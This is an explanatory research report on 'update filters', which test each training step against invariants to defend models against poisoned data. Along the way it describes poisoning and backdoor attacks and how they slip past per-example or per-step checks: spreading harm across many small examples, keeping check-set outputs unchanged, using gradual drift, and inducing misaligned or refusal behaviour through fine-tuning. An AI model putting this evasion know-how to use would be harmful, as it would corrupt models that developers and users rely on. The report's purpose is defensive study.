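# Filtering training updates against invariants as a defense against untrusted data

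## What is an update filter, and what is it meant to stop?

An update filter is a procedure that tests a proposed training step on a copy of a machine-learning model before the step takes effect. If the copy still has all the properties the developer wants to preserve (the invariants), the training software accepts the step. Otherwise, it discards the step and continues from the old model. The aim is to let developers train on data from people they cannot vouch for. The scheme has no standard name, so this report calls it an "update filter". Few researchers have tried it on single steps against deliberate attacks, so most of the evidence comes from related methods: tools against unstable training, defenses for spam filters, tests of whole fine-tuning jobs, and checks on work submitted by anonymous contributors.

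### How a model learns

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has 23.1 billion of them. A loss function expresses the model's error on an example as one number, and lower is better. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

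new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so the training software draws a mini-batch, a sample of examples that is small relative to the dataset, and uses its average gradient. The batches of the 23-billion-weight model grew from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has already had its main training, usually with far less data, to fit it to a task or a style.

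An attacker who can only contribute data cannot change the weights directly. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that all such attacks work through the gradients that the victim's own software computes. This makes the training step a natural place to check for them.

### Where untrusted data comes from

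Language models learn mostly from public web text, which anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples, and adds that the contractors who write fine-tuning data could include infiltrators.

Companies that sell fine-tuning accept training files from their customers. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI described how fine-tuning on 10 explicitly harmful examples overrode many of the safety guardrails of two models, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service. User feedback can do damage even without an attacker. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI listed a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the changes that may have contributed.

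In some projects, outsiders supply the weight changes directly. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight language model trained over the internet by participants nobody had approved in advance.

Real attacks go back at least a decade. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and campaigns that sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. These attacks relied on the systems continuing to learn from new input after release.

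### Three aims of poisoning

Data poisoning means placing examples in the training data to change what the model learns. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall performance. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues did this to a spam filter. After training on their messages, the filter treated everyday words as signs of spam and blocked so much legitimate mail that a user would probably have switched it off.

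Targeted poisoning changes a model's behavior on a few chosen inputs. The same researchers made an email filter block one legitimate email that an attacker wanted the recipient to miss.

A backdoor is learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, an image classifier learned to assign any picture with a small added patch to a class the attacker chose.

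The difference matters because a filter can only react to what it measures. NIST observes that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance figures, and calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A backdoor can go undetected in ordinary evaluation because the model gives normal results when the trigger is absent.

### The procedure

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes the closest published match to an update filter. The procedure below generalizes its method to several invariants.

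1. Save the current weights, together with whatever the optimizer (the routine that turns gradients into steps) has stored.
2. Draw a batch and compute the candidate step.
3. Apply the step to a copy of the model.
4. Measure each invariant on the copy, using a check set: trusted inputs that never enter training.
5. If every measurement is within its tolerance, the copy becomes the model.
6. Otherwise discard the copy, restore the saved weights and optimizer state, and go on to the next batch.

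The step passes only if *m* − *r* ≤ *ε* for every invariant, where *m* is the measurement on the copy, *r* is its reference value and *ε* is the tolerance. Higher measurements are worse.

Or used a single invariant, the average loss on 16 fixed examples, and compared it with a moving average of its values at earlier accepted steps. To test this, Or trained a small image classifier and a small character-level language model for 250 steps each, multiplying the gradients by 300 for ten steps starting at step 120. Over 20 repetitions, the classifier's loss jumped sharply and recovered slowly without the filter, but peaked lower and settled sooner with it. The language model behaved similarly. The filter evidently works against an obvious failure, but Or designed it to prevent instability, and multiplying gradients by 300 is a poor test of whether it would stop a poisoner who tries to go unnoticed.

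A simpler kind of filter is already in regular use. According to *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), all recent models in the open Olmo family train with an optimizer that skips any step whose gradient is abnormally large. This check takes very little compute because it doesn't test the model, but for the same reason it misses harmful steps of ordinary size.

### Why the optimizer's memory must go back too

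Restoring the weights alone does not undo a rejected step, because the step's gradient has also changed the optimizer's running averages. Adam, which is used to train many large models, keeps two averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares (*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, 2025). Each step's length is the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. With common settings, 90% of the first average and 99.9% of the second carry over from one step to the next.

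The following example shows what happens if a filter doesn't restore the averages. Suppose the gradient of one weight has been 1 for a long time, so both averages are 1 and each step has length 1 (in units of the learning rate). A poisoned batch then arrives with a gradient of −100. The first average becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, and the second rises to about 11. The candidate step would move the weight 9.1/√11, or about 2.7 units, in the wrong direction. The filter rejects the step and restores the weight, but leaves the averages at −9.1 and about 11.

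The next batch is harmless and its gradient is 1 again, but the first average is still about −8.1, so the weight moves 2.4 units the wrong way. If all the following steps pass, the weight keeps moving the wrong way for 21 of them and travels about 18 units, more than six times the length of the step the filter rejected. Even after 200 steps, the inflated second average keeps each step to about a third of its normal length.

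The filter also checks those later steps. Either they are small enough to pass and the poison enters gradually, or they fail and the failure is wrongly attributed to harmless batches.

Published analyses agree with this account. In *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026), a spike of size *M* decays after *t* steps to β₁ᵗ*M* in the first average and β₂ᵗ*M*² in the second, where β₁ and β₂ are the carry-over rates. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated a single spike and found that the first average took about 50 steps to recover and the second took more than 200.

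Or's procedure therefore restores the full state. *VeilTune* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on encrypted data, also preserves the full state. Arithmetic errors occasionally corrupt a gradient, and the method skips those steps, leaving the weights and both averages unchanged. On one two-way classification task, accuracy was 65.7% with skipping and 52.7%, close to chance, without it. Without skipping, the bad gradients affected both the weights and the averages, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage came through each.

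### The choices a designer has to make

The update being filtered can be a single example, as in Reject on Negative Impact, an early defense for spam filters, or a batch, as in Or's experiments. In the Covenant-72B run, it was one contributor's submission. Each participant trained for 30 steps on roughly 12 million tokens and submitted the total weight change, called a pseudo-gradient. For a sample of participants, a validator then compared the loss before and after applying that change. An update can also be a whole round of fine-tuning. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains small language models and reverts any round that makes them worse. In one case, 17 added examples lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system went back to the earlier model.

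Rejecting a small unit discards little good data and locates the bad data more precisely, but a small unit's effect may be too slight to measure. In a batch of 25 million tokens, a poisoned document of 1,000 tokens contributes about one part in 25,000 of the average. A large unit has a clearer effect and requires fewer tests, but rejecting it discards much good data along with the bad.

The choices of reference model and tolerance belong together. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a rule for models that many participants train jointly. A round is accepted if each accuracy score is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and a further robustness measure has moved by no more than 10%. This stops a sudden collapse, but if accuracy falls by 10% in each of seven rounds, every round passes and less than half of the original accuracy remains (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Or's guarantee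 has the same gap. It limits the rise in measured loss to one tolerance per step, so the total rise over thousands of steps is barely limited.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit this kind of drift. They tested a network attack detector that was retrained from scratch every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding whatever the old detector had flagged. Poisoning that began small and grew by 5% or 15% a week substantially raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks.

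Comparing against a fixed earlier model closes that gap, but the filter can then miss the loss of later gains. If accuracy has climbed from 60% to 80% since that model was saved, a fall back to 60% still passes. Using both references seems sensible, though it does not settle how tight the tolerance should be. A tolerance of zero would reject many harmless updates, because they also make some measurements slightly worse.

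When a filter rejects an update, the simplest response is to drop the batch and continue training. *VeilTune* suggests that this may do little harm. It lost about half of all steps on its longest inputs, and leaving those steps out of ordinary, unencrypted training changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. But those losses came from arithmetic errors. A filter against poisoning may repeatedly reject the same kind of honest but unusual data, and the model would then never learn it.

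The software can also retry with a smaller step. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of defenses for jointly trained models, lists such scaling alongside removal. Shrinking a harmful step doesn't change its direction, so this works better for steps that are merely too long than for malicious ones. A third option is to act against the source. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes the validation scheme behind Covenant-72B, which lowers a contributor's running score when they fail a quick check. This kind of quarantine requires a record of who sent what, which scraped web text rarely provides.

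### Effects instead of appearances

An update filter measures the effect of a training step on the model in its current state, regardless of how the data looks. The more familiar defense is to screen the data before training for examples that are offensive, mislabeled or statistically odd.

Harmful training data can look harmless. The Stanford HAI brief describes explicitly harmful examples as well as others that content moderation tools did not flag. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) covers eight attacks that basic moderation of the dataset could not detect, and proposes an AI auditor that examines the data together with the models before and after fine-tuning. This auditor is similar to an update filter, but it evaluates a whole fine-tuning job at once.

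An example's effect also depends on the model being trained on it. Hong and colleagues found that gradient size distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones more strongly when they retrained a finished model than when they trained one from scratch. The finished model had already learned the clean examples, so those produced only small gradients. The two models also differed in design, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear. OpenAI reported that several changes in the sycophantic update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused harm in combination, which inspecting each change separately would not reveal.

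The two defenses are easy to combine. Microsoft, for example, scans customers' fine-tuning data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

### What the filter has to trust

An update filter replaces trust in the training data with trust in three other things, the first of which is the check set. Anyone who can write to it can redefine what counts as damage. Someone who can only read it may be able to craft poison that doesn't change the model's outputs on those inputs, which is a real worry with 16 fixed examples. Huang, Joseph and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm and to rely on as few secrets as possible. Keeping the check set private is more realistic than hiding the method, but it can still leak.

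The second is the test code. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one under identical settings. The reply said that OpenAI had rolled out a fix and suggested retrying rejected jobs in a day or two. The verdict had changed without an attack or any change to the data. Deliberate tampering would be worse, and NIST regards defending against attackers who control the training source code as a largely unsolved problem.

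Finally, if the starting model already contains a backdoor, the backdoor counts as normal in a comparison with that model, and a later step that happened to remove it would score no better on the test.

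## What did the first experiments on rejecting harmful data show?

The first defenses that judged training data by its measured effect tested individual emails rather than training steps. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and proposed a defense called Reject on Negative Impact. The defender trains SpamBayes with and without each new email and leaves out any email that causes many more errors.

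### One email at a time

SpamBayes learns by counting words. Before some smoothing, the spam score of a word is

score = *H* · *s* / (*H* · *s* + *S* · *h*)

where *S* and *H* are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and *s* and *h* are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score of 0 means that the word has appeared only in legitimate mail, and a score of 1 means only in spam. SpamBayes combines the scores of an email's most telling words and labels the email spam, legitimate or unsure.

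The indiscriminate attack on a spam filter described earlier is a dictionary attack, in which each email contains tens of thousands of everyday words. When such emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 emails, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of one email by training SpamBayes twice, first on 20 emails and then on the same 20 plus that email. They counted how many more mistakes the second version made on a check set of 50 emails, and averaged the result over five random draws of both sets.

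A single email has a visible effect because the training set is tiny. Suppose a word appears in a fifth of legitimate emails and in no spam. With 10 training emails of each kind, adding one spam email that contains the word raises the word's score from 0 to 0.31. With 5,000 of each kind, it raises the score only to 0.001.

The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Training on any dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails that SpamBayes classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while training on an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers catches every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam. However, that threshold is based on the same emails it sorts, and the test did not check whether the defense would wrongly reject legitimate emails. Nelson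 and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues ran a larger trial in *The security of machine learning* (2010), this time setting the threshold in advance. They first measured the effects of 50 emails from the existing inbox, then rejected any new email whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. This again removed every dictionary email, but it also wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam.

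These false rejections did little harm to accuracy. With no attack under way, SpamBayes's recognition of legitimate mail fell from 97% to 95%, but its recognition of spam rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because some honest training emails had been making it less accurate. The larger drawback was that the unoptimized test made training about a hundred times slower. Barreno and colleagues also warned that the defense might reject a new kind of spam because it looked unlike earlier spam, which would slow learning just when the filter needed to adapt. They did not measure how often this happens.

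Dictionary attacks are also unusually easy to notice. In one of the 2008 experiments, the attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested Reject on Negative Impact on regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. The defense did much worse there against optimized poison, raising the mean squared error by 18.11% compared with no defense.

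### When the damage lies outside the check set

The 2008 experiments had already exposed a more basic weakness in Reject on Negative Impact, which could not distinguish the spam used in a focused attack from ordinary spam. Focused attack spam contains words likely to appear in one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The targeted email has not arrived yet, so it cannot be in the check set, and the emails in the check set may share few words with it.

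In experiments by Barreno and colleagues, the defense removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed 10% of the words in the target email. It removed 25% when the attacker knew every word, because the attack then overlapped more with other mail. Even so, SpamBayes recognized only 21% of the target emails as legitimate, compared with none without the defense.

An obvious repair is to add the target to the check set. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) did this in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* and called their version target-aware. The defender trains several models on small random subsets of the data, adds one suspicious example to each subset, retrains, and removes the example if too large a share of the models now misclassify the target. The defender then repeats the procedure with a stricter limit. As Hong and colleagues point out, this assumes that the defender knows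 the attacker's target. The method can help trace the cause of a mistake that someone has already noticed, but it offers little protection against an unknown target.

Suciu and colleagues tested both versions against StingRay, their own targeted poisoning attack. StingRay adds or alters a modest number of training examples so that the model misclassifies one chosen input while its overall performance hardly changes. The examples keep their correct labels. The researchers attacked four systems: an image classifier, a detector of malicious Android apps, a system that predicts from Twitter posts which software flaws criminals will exploit, and one that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. The results below are for an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

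| System | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks that Reject on Negative Impact reversed | Successful attacks that the target-aware version reversed | Performance left after the target-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 70% | too costly to run | too costly to run | – |
| Android malware detector | 50% | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Exploit predictor | 6% | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Data breach predictor | 34% | did not finish | 20% | 96% |

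The last column gives performance as a share of the clean model's. The target-aware version did best on the exploit predictor, but the model lost a third of its performance.

The two zeros come from a test that was somewhat unfair to the original defense. Suciu and colleagues assumed that no trusted check set was available, so the defense had to measure damage on data that might contain poison. On the malware detector, they could compare only the 97 attacks for which the computation finished in time. A trusted check set would probably not have changed much, though, because the four systems kept between 97% and 100% of their normal performance after the attacks, which left very little general damage to detect.

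### Why harmless-looking examples can be harmful together

The target-aware version tests examples one at a time, so it missed most of StingRay even though it was checking the right input.

Suppose a malware detector gives a malicious app a score of 50 and flags anything above zero. An attacker contributes 100 examples, each of which lowers the score by 1. Together they bring it down to −50, and the app passes as harmless. But a defender who tests each example separately only sees the score drop from 50 to 49, which doesn't change the verdict.

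The defender could look at the score instead of the verdict and set a stricter limit. But if honest examples typically move the score by 2 in either direction, a limit that catches the poison will also reject most of the honest data. In experiments by Suciu and colleagues, lowering the limit caught more poisoned examples but also rejected more honest ones, and the attacker could respond with examples that each had an even smaller effect. The same difficulty arises when an attacker spreads the harm over many training steps.

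### Testing everything from one source

The 100 examples would be much easier to detect as a group. Together they move the score by 100. If the effects of honest examples are independent and equally likely to go either way, 100 of them would move the score by only about 20 (2 × √100), because those effects would mostly cancel out.

The defender therefore needs to know which examples belong together. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues grouped examples by provenance, the record of where each one came from, such as a sensor or a user account. For each source, the defender trains one model with that source's data and one without, and rejects all of the data if the model trained without it does better on trusted examples. Testing whole sources also saves computation, because the number of retrainings depends on the number of sources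 rather than the number of examples.

The researchers simulated devices that sent training data to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two categories. In one setting, each device sent 10 examples and an attacker controlled 20% of the devices. Accuracy was 50% without a defense, no better than guessing, and 51% with the calibrated form of Reject on Negative Impact. Rejecting data by source raised accuracy to 75%. Removing exactly the poisoned examples would have given 90%.

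In another setting, with 50 examples per device and an attacker controlling 10% of the devices, rejecting by source lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%, while the one-at-a-time test raised it to 89%. Baracaldo and colleagues concluded that wrongly rejecting a source does a lot of harm when each source contributes a lot of data, so their follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, added a calibration step. The defender first measures how much performance changes when an honest source is added or left out, then rejects a source only if its effect is unusually bad by that standard.

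Both papers made the task easier than it might be in practice. Every device sent either only poison or only honest data, and no device could forge its identity. An attacker who opens 100 accounts and sends one example from each would leave the defender judging examples one at a time again. The attacks also aimed to lower overall accuracy. Grouping magnifies damage that is measurable on the check set, but the check set still lacks any target the defender doesn't know about, so grouping solves only part of the problem that StingRay poses.

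### How much trusted data is enough?

These defenses need trusted examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a developer who has a lot of it could train on it alone. Rejection is therefore most useful when there is enough trusted data to test a model but too little to train a good one.

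In a test by Baracaldo and colleagues with two compromised devices and ten honest ones, their first method needed at least 120 trusted examples to improve on having no defense. With 280, it removed nearly all of the poison. The problem was synthetic and each example had only two features, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many trusted examples a language model would need.

The follow-up paper also describes a version that needs no trusted data. The defender sets aside part of each source's data for evaluation, and ignores a source's own examples when judging that source. This helped only when less than a quarter of the data was poisoned.

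It also let attackers protect each other. In one simulation, removing a poisoned source reduced measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so the source looked valuable. Accuracy fell because a second malicious source had contributed evaluation examples that the poisoned model got right and a cleaner model got wrong. The defender could still catch the second source and then recheck the first, but rechecking the remaining sources after every rejection makes the number of retrainings grow with the square of the number of sources.

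### Rejecting data while the model learns

Some systems learn continuously, and retraining them for every new example is impractical. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studied a network attack detector of this kind. The detector stores a central point representing normal traffic, flags anything too far from it, and updates the point as new traffic arrives. An attacker can gradually move the point toward an attack they want the detector to accept.

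As the attacker moves the point away from normal traffic, the detector raises more false alarms. The proposed defense measures the false alarm rate on examples kept out of training and switches off learning when the rate passes a fixed limit. The paper proves that this also limits the total distance the attacker can move the point. This early defense resembles filtering updates against a fixed standard, which avoids the slow drift that can occur when each step has its own tolerance. However, it stops all learning instead of discarding one update, so an attacker could presumably trigger it to keep the detector from learning.

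*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) tested a defense that rejects individual examples. Before training on each example, the current model estimates the probability that the example's label is correct. If the probability is below a threshold, the software skips the example and leaves the weights unchanged.

The first experiments tested the rejection rule on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, using a threshold of 10%. Without the rule, an attacker who supplied about a tenth of the data raised how often the classifier confused sixes and nines from 12% to 25%. With the rule, the attack had no visible effect, and the rule did no visible harm when there was no attack. The researchers noted that a high threshold would also stop the model from adapting to real changes in the data, and that subtler attacks might get through.

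The same paper describes an alternative that rejects nothing. It combines a fast-learning model with a slow-learning one and gives more weight to whichever currently does better on 200 trusted examples. Before the attack, the fast model had 92% of the weight. During the attack its share fell to 8%, and the rest went to the slow model, which the poison had barely changed.

The rejection rule of Collinge and colleagues takes little compute because it measures only how surprising an example is to the current model, not what effect the example would have. But harmful data need not be surprising. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), for example, attackers poisoned 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples so that a language model with 7 billion weights would learn to refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated only 48% of the poison, about what random removal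 would achieve. The paper suggests that the model had already learned how to refuse during its safety training, so the poisoned examples were easy for it. An update filter could in principle catch this kind of poison, but only if its check set included the kind of requests the attackers had chosen.

### From retraining to single steps

Unlike most of these defenses, an update filter needs only measurements on the copy, with no retraining. Reject on Negative Impact trains a new model for every example it tests. That is feasible for a model that just counts words, but for the image classifier in the StingRay study, a single pass would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks.

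A single training step gives a weaker signal than retraining, because it shows only one small change to the model, while retraining shows everything an example contributes to the finished model. Nelson and colleagues could also magnify an email's effect by shrinking the training set to 20 messages. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that the choice of such subsets affects both how many harmful examples a defender finds and how many harmless ones they flag by mistake. An update filter has no subsets to choose, and the current model may already have been trained on millions of other examples.

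The early defenses also had an easier property to protect. They measured accuracy or error rates, and a spam filter has little to do besides sort mail correctly. A language model can start to comply with dangerous requests while staying just as accurate on ordinary questions, so a filter for its updates has to measure more than accuracy.

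## Which properties can be checked after a single step?

An update filter can test four kinds of property. It can check that the training software worked correctly, that the updated copy of the model still behaves well on a check set, that a mathematical statement holds for every input in some region, or that the weights and internal activity have not shifted suspiciously. Properties that a developer can state more precisely generally cover less of what the developer cares about.

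### Numbers and software rules

The simplest property to check is that every gradient is a finite number. Many models are trained partly in 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory but covers a narrow range of values. To keep small gradients from rounding to zero, the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before it computes the gradients, then divides them by the same factor. If the factor is too large, some gradients overflow and become infinite or undefined. The software then skips the step and lowers the factor. This check needs no tolerance, but it gives little protection against poisoning, because poisoned examples normally produce finite gradients.

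A limit on the size of the update is nearly as simple. The software squares every weight change, adds up the squares, takes the square root of the total and rejects the step if the result exceeds a limit *r*. After *n* accepted steps, the weights are at most *n* × *r* away from where they started. But the limit misses harmful steps of ordinary size, as does the Olmo rule of skipping abnormally large gradients.

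Rules about the software can be much more specific. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, describes TrainCheck, a tool that infers such rules from working training programs and checks them in later runs. The paper's main example is BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 processors for three and a half months. The software divided most layers among the processors but kept full copies of some small layers on several. Because of a bug, it limited the gradients of those small layers on the first processor only, and the copies diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice.

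TrainCheck first records function calls and changes to the model and optimizer while known-good sample programs run. It then generates candidate rules from templates. One template requires two values to match, another requires one event to happen during another, and a third requires certain functions to run in a fixed order. For each candidate, TrainCheck collects the recorded cases that satisfy the rule and those that violate it, and searches for a condition that separates the two groups. If it finds no such condition, it discards the candidate. For BLOOM, the resulting rule required a layer's weights to match across processors unless the software had divided that layer among them.

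Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors that had caused no crash or error message. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the error taking effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two. TrainCheck missed an error in calculating the number of training steps and a fault in the code that saves the model. On training programs without known bugs, its false alarm rate stayed below 2% when it had learned the rules from five or six sample programs.

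Checking whether two copies of a layer match gives a yes-or-no answer, even though loss fluctuates from batch to batch. The researchers had expected to need probabilistic rules because training is partly random, but they found that the randomness mostly disappears at this lower level.

A poisoned batch breaks none of these rules, because the software processes it as intended and the harm comes from its content. TrainCheck is therefore more useful for protecting the filter's own code. For example, a rule could require the weights and both optimizer averages to match the saved ones after every rejection. This rule fits TrainCheck's matching template, though Jiang and colleagues did not try it. The filter would also need to keep more than one saved state, because TrainCheck caught the BLOOM bug one step after it took effect.

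### Behavior on a check set

Poisoning is meant to change what a model does, so the most direct check is to run the copy on trusted inputs and measure its outputs. Four measurements are common:

- Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the copy gives to the correct answer. It changes a little with almost every step.
- Accuracy is the share of questions that the copy answers correctly. With 100 questions it can only change by whole percentage points, so it often misses small shifts in probability.
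- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the copy declines. Measuring it requires generating answers and then classifying them, usually with another language model.
- Agreement compares the copy's outputs with those of the reference model, so it needs no correct answers.

A standard measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) · log(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

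where *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities that the reference model and the copy give to output *y*, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Suppose the reference model refuses a request with probability 99% and the copy with probability 90%. If refusing and complying are the only outputs, *D* is about 0.07, compared with 0 for identical models. A single sampled answer would probably still be a refusal, so the refusal rate on a small check set might not change at all. The drawback is that *D* also rises when the copy improves. Agreement therefore works best on inputs where the model should stay as it is, such as harmful requests.

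If the copy passes, the developer knows that it behaves acceptably on those inputs, within sampling error. The test doesn't show how the copy behaves on other inputs, including any that contain a trigger, and a theorem on black-box evaluation limits what any amount of such testing can show about them.

A single step must also change behavior enough to measure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a language model with about 7 billion weights in six separate runs, using normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of a medical dataset and a math dataset. They saved the model every two steps, and another language model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate), hallucination (making up facts) and coherence.

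In the misaligned medical runs, the evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16, 3–4% of the way through training. By step 20 it had reached about 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. If each run went through its data once, a step used about 18 examples, so fewer than 300 examples were enough to start the change. Hallucination rose earlier, from step 2. With normal data, the scores stayed near zero throughout.

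Between steps 14 and 20, the evil score rose by roughly five to eight points per step, which a reasonably precise test could detect. But the earlier steps, which presumably contributed to the later rise, would have passed the same test, so a filter that discards only the failing step would keep them. These runs also used whole datasets of misaligned examples, and a poisoner who controls a small share of the data would probably move the scores more slowly.

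Park and colleagues suggest using hallucination as an early warning of evil behavior. They report that hallucination came first by 18 to 22 checkpoints, which is 36 to 44 steps. That gap is inconsistent with the evil score, which was already rising at step 16. The evidence seems stronger for the order of the two than for the size of the gap.

The choice of measurement mattered more in the math runs. Hallucination scores rose above 60, while evil scores stayed below 1 and coherence fell by less than 3.5%. A filter that checked only evil or coherence scores would have accepted nearly every step.

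### Proofs that cover every input in a region

However large a check set is, it contains a finite number of inputs. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the task as deciding whether

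ψ(*f*(*x*)) is true for every *x* in *X*

where *f* is the network, *X* is the region of inputs and ψ is the required property of the output. For an image classifier, ψ is usually that the label stays the same.

Most verifiers start by computing, layer by layer, the range of values that the network can produce. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them, which gives 2*x*₁, so the output also lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the ranges gives −4 to 4 instead, so it can't prove that the output never exceeds 3. Methods that track how the values depend on the original inputs give tighter ranges but need more computation and memory.

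When the ranges are too loose to settle whether the property holds, a complete verifier divides the problem into cases. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The verifier picks one unit and recomputes the ranges twice, once assuming that the unit's input is positive and once assuming that it is negative. It keeps splitting until it has proved the property in every case or found an input that violates it. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every unit, so 50 units could require 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion.

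*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used in an annual contest for verifiers. Research groups and companies, including some contestants, proposed these networks. The table below shows some of them and the size of each problem, but not how often the verifiers solved it.

| Network | Weights | Input values |
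|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of weights alone can be a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large but have only five inputs, and some VGG-16 tasks vary only a single pixel. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit at roughly 10 million weights, beyond which verifiers run out of time or produce ranges too loose to be useful.

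Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are especially hard to verify because they multiply internal values together. The team behind one of the competing verifiers proposed the small vision transformers in the table and limited them to two or three layers to keep them manageable. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) say transformer verification is at a very early stage. They tested their method on ten models that classify the sentiment of short texts, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. The 23-billion-weight model mentioned earlier is about 300,000 times larger than the small vision transformers in the table. For models of that kind, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that developers still rely mainly on probing and testing.

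Proofs face two obstacles besides size. First, the property has to be written as a region of inputs and a condition on outputs. Liu and colleagues do this for sentiment labels, proving that a label stays the same when the numbers representing certain words change slightly, which protects against some swaps of synonyms. It is hard to see how anyone would write "refuses to help with dangerous requests" this way. Second, a proof applies to the network as a mathematical object, so it does not rule out a backdoor added afterward, when a compiler turns the network into a runnable program. The survey of architectural backdoors describes such attacks.

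### Reusing a proof after the weights change

An update filter would need a new proof after every step. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reuse part of the previous proof. Its tool, IVAN, stores the tree of cases from the old proof. For the changed network, it starts from the final cases in that tree and leaves out the divisions that helped little the first time. In the paper's illustrative example, the original proof required nine range calculations and the new one required three.

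IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as ordinary verification on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on collision-avoidance networks. The changes to the networks included quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. Ugare and colleagues also proved that the old division into cases still works if the weights change by less than a certain amount. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same pattern for another type of verifier, where many old results carry over after a small change but much of the work has to be redone after a large one.

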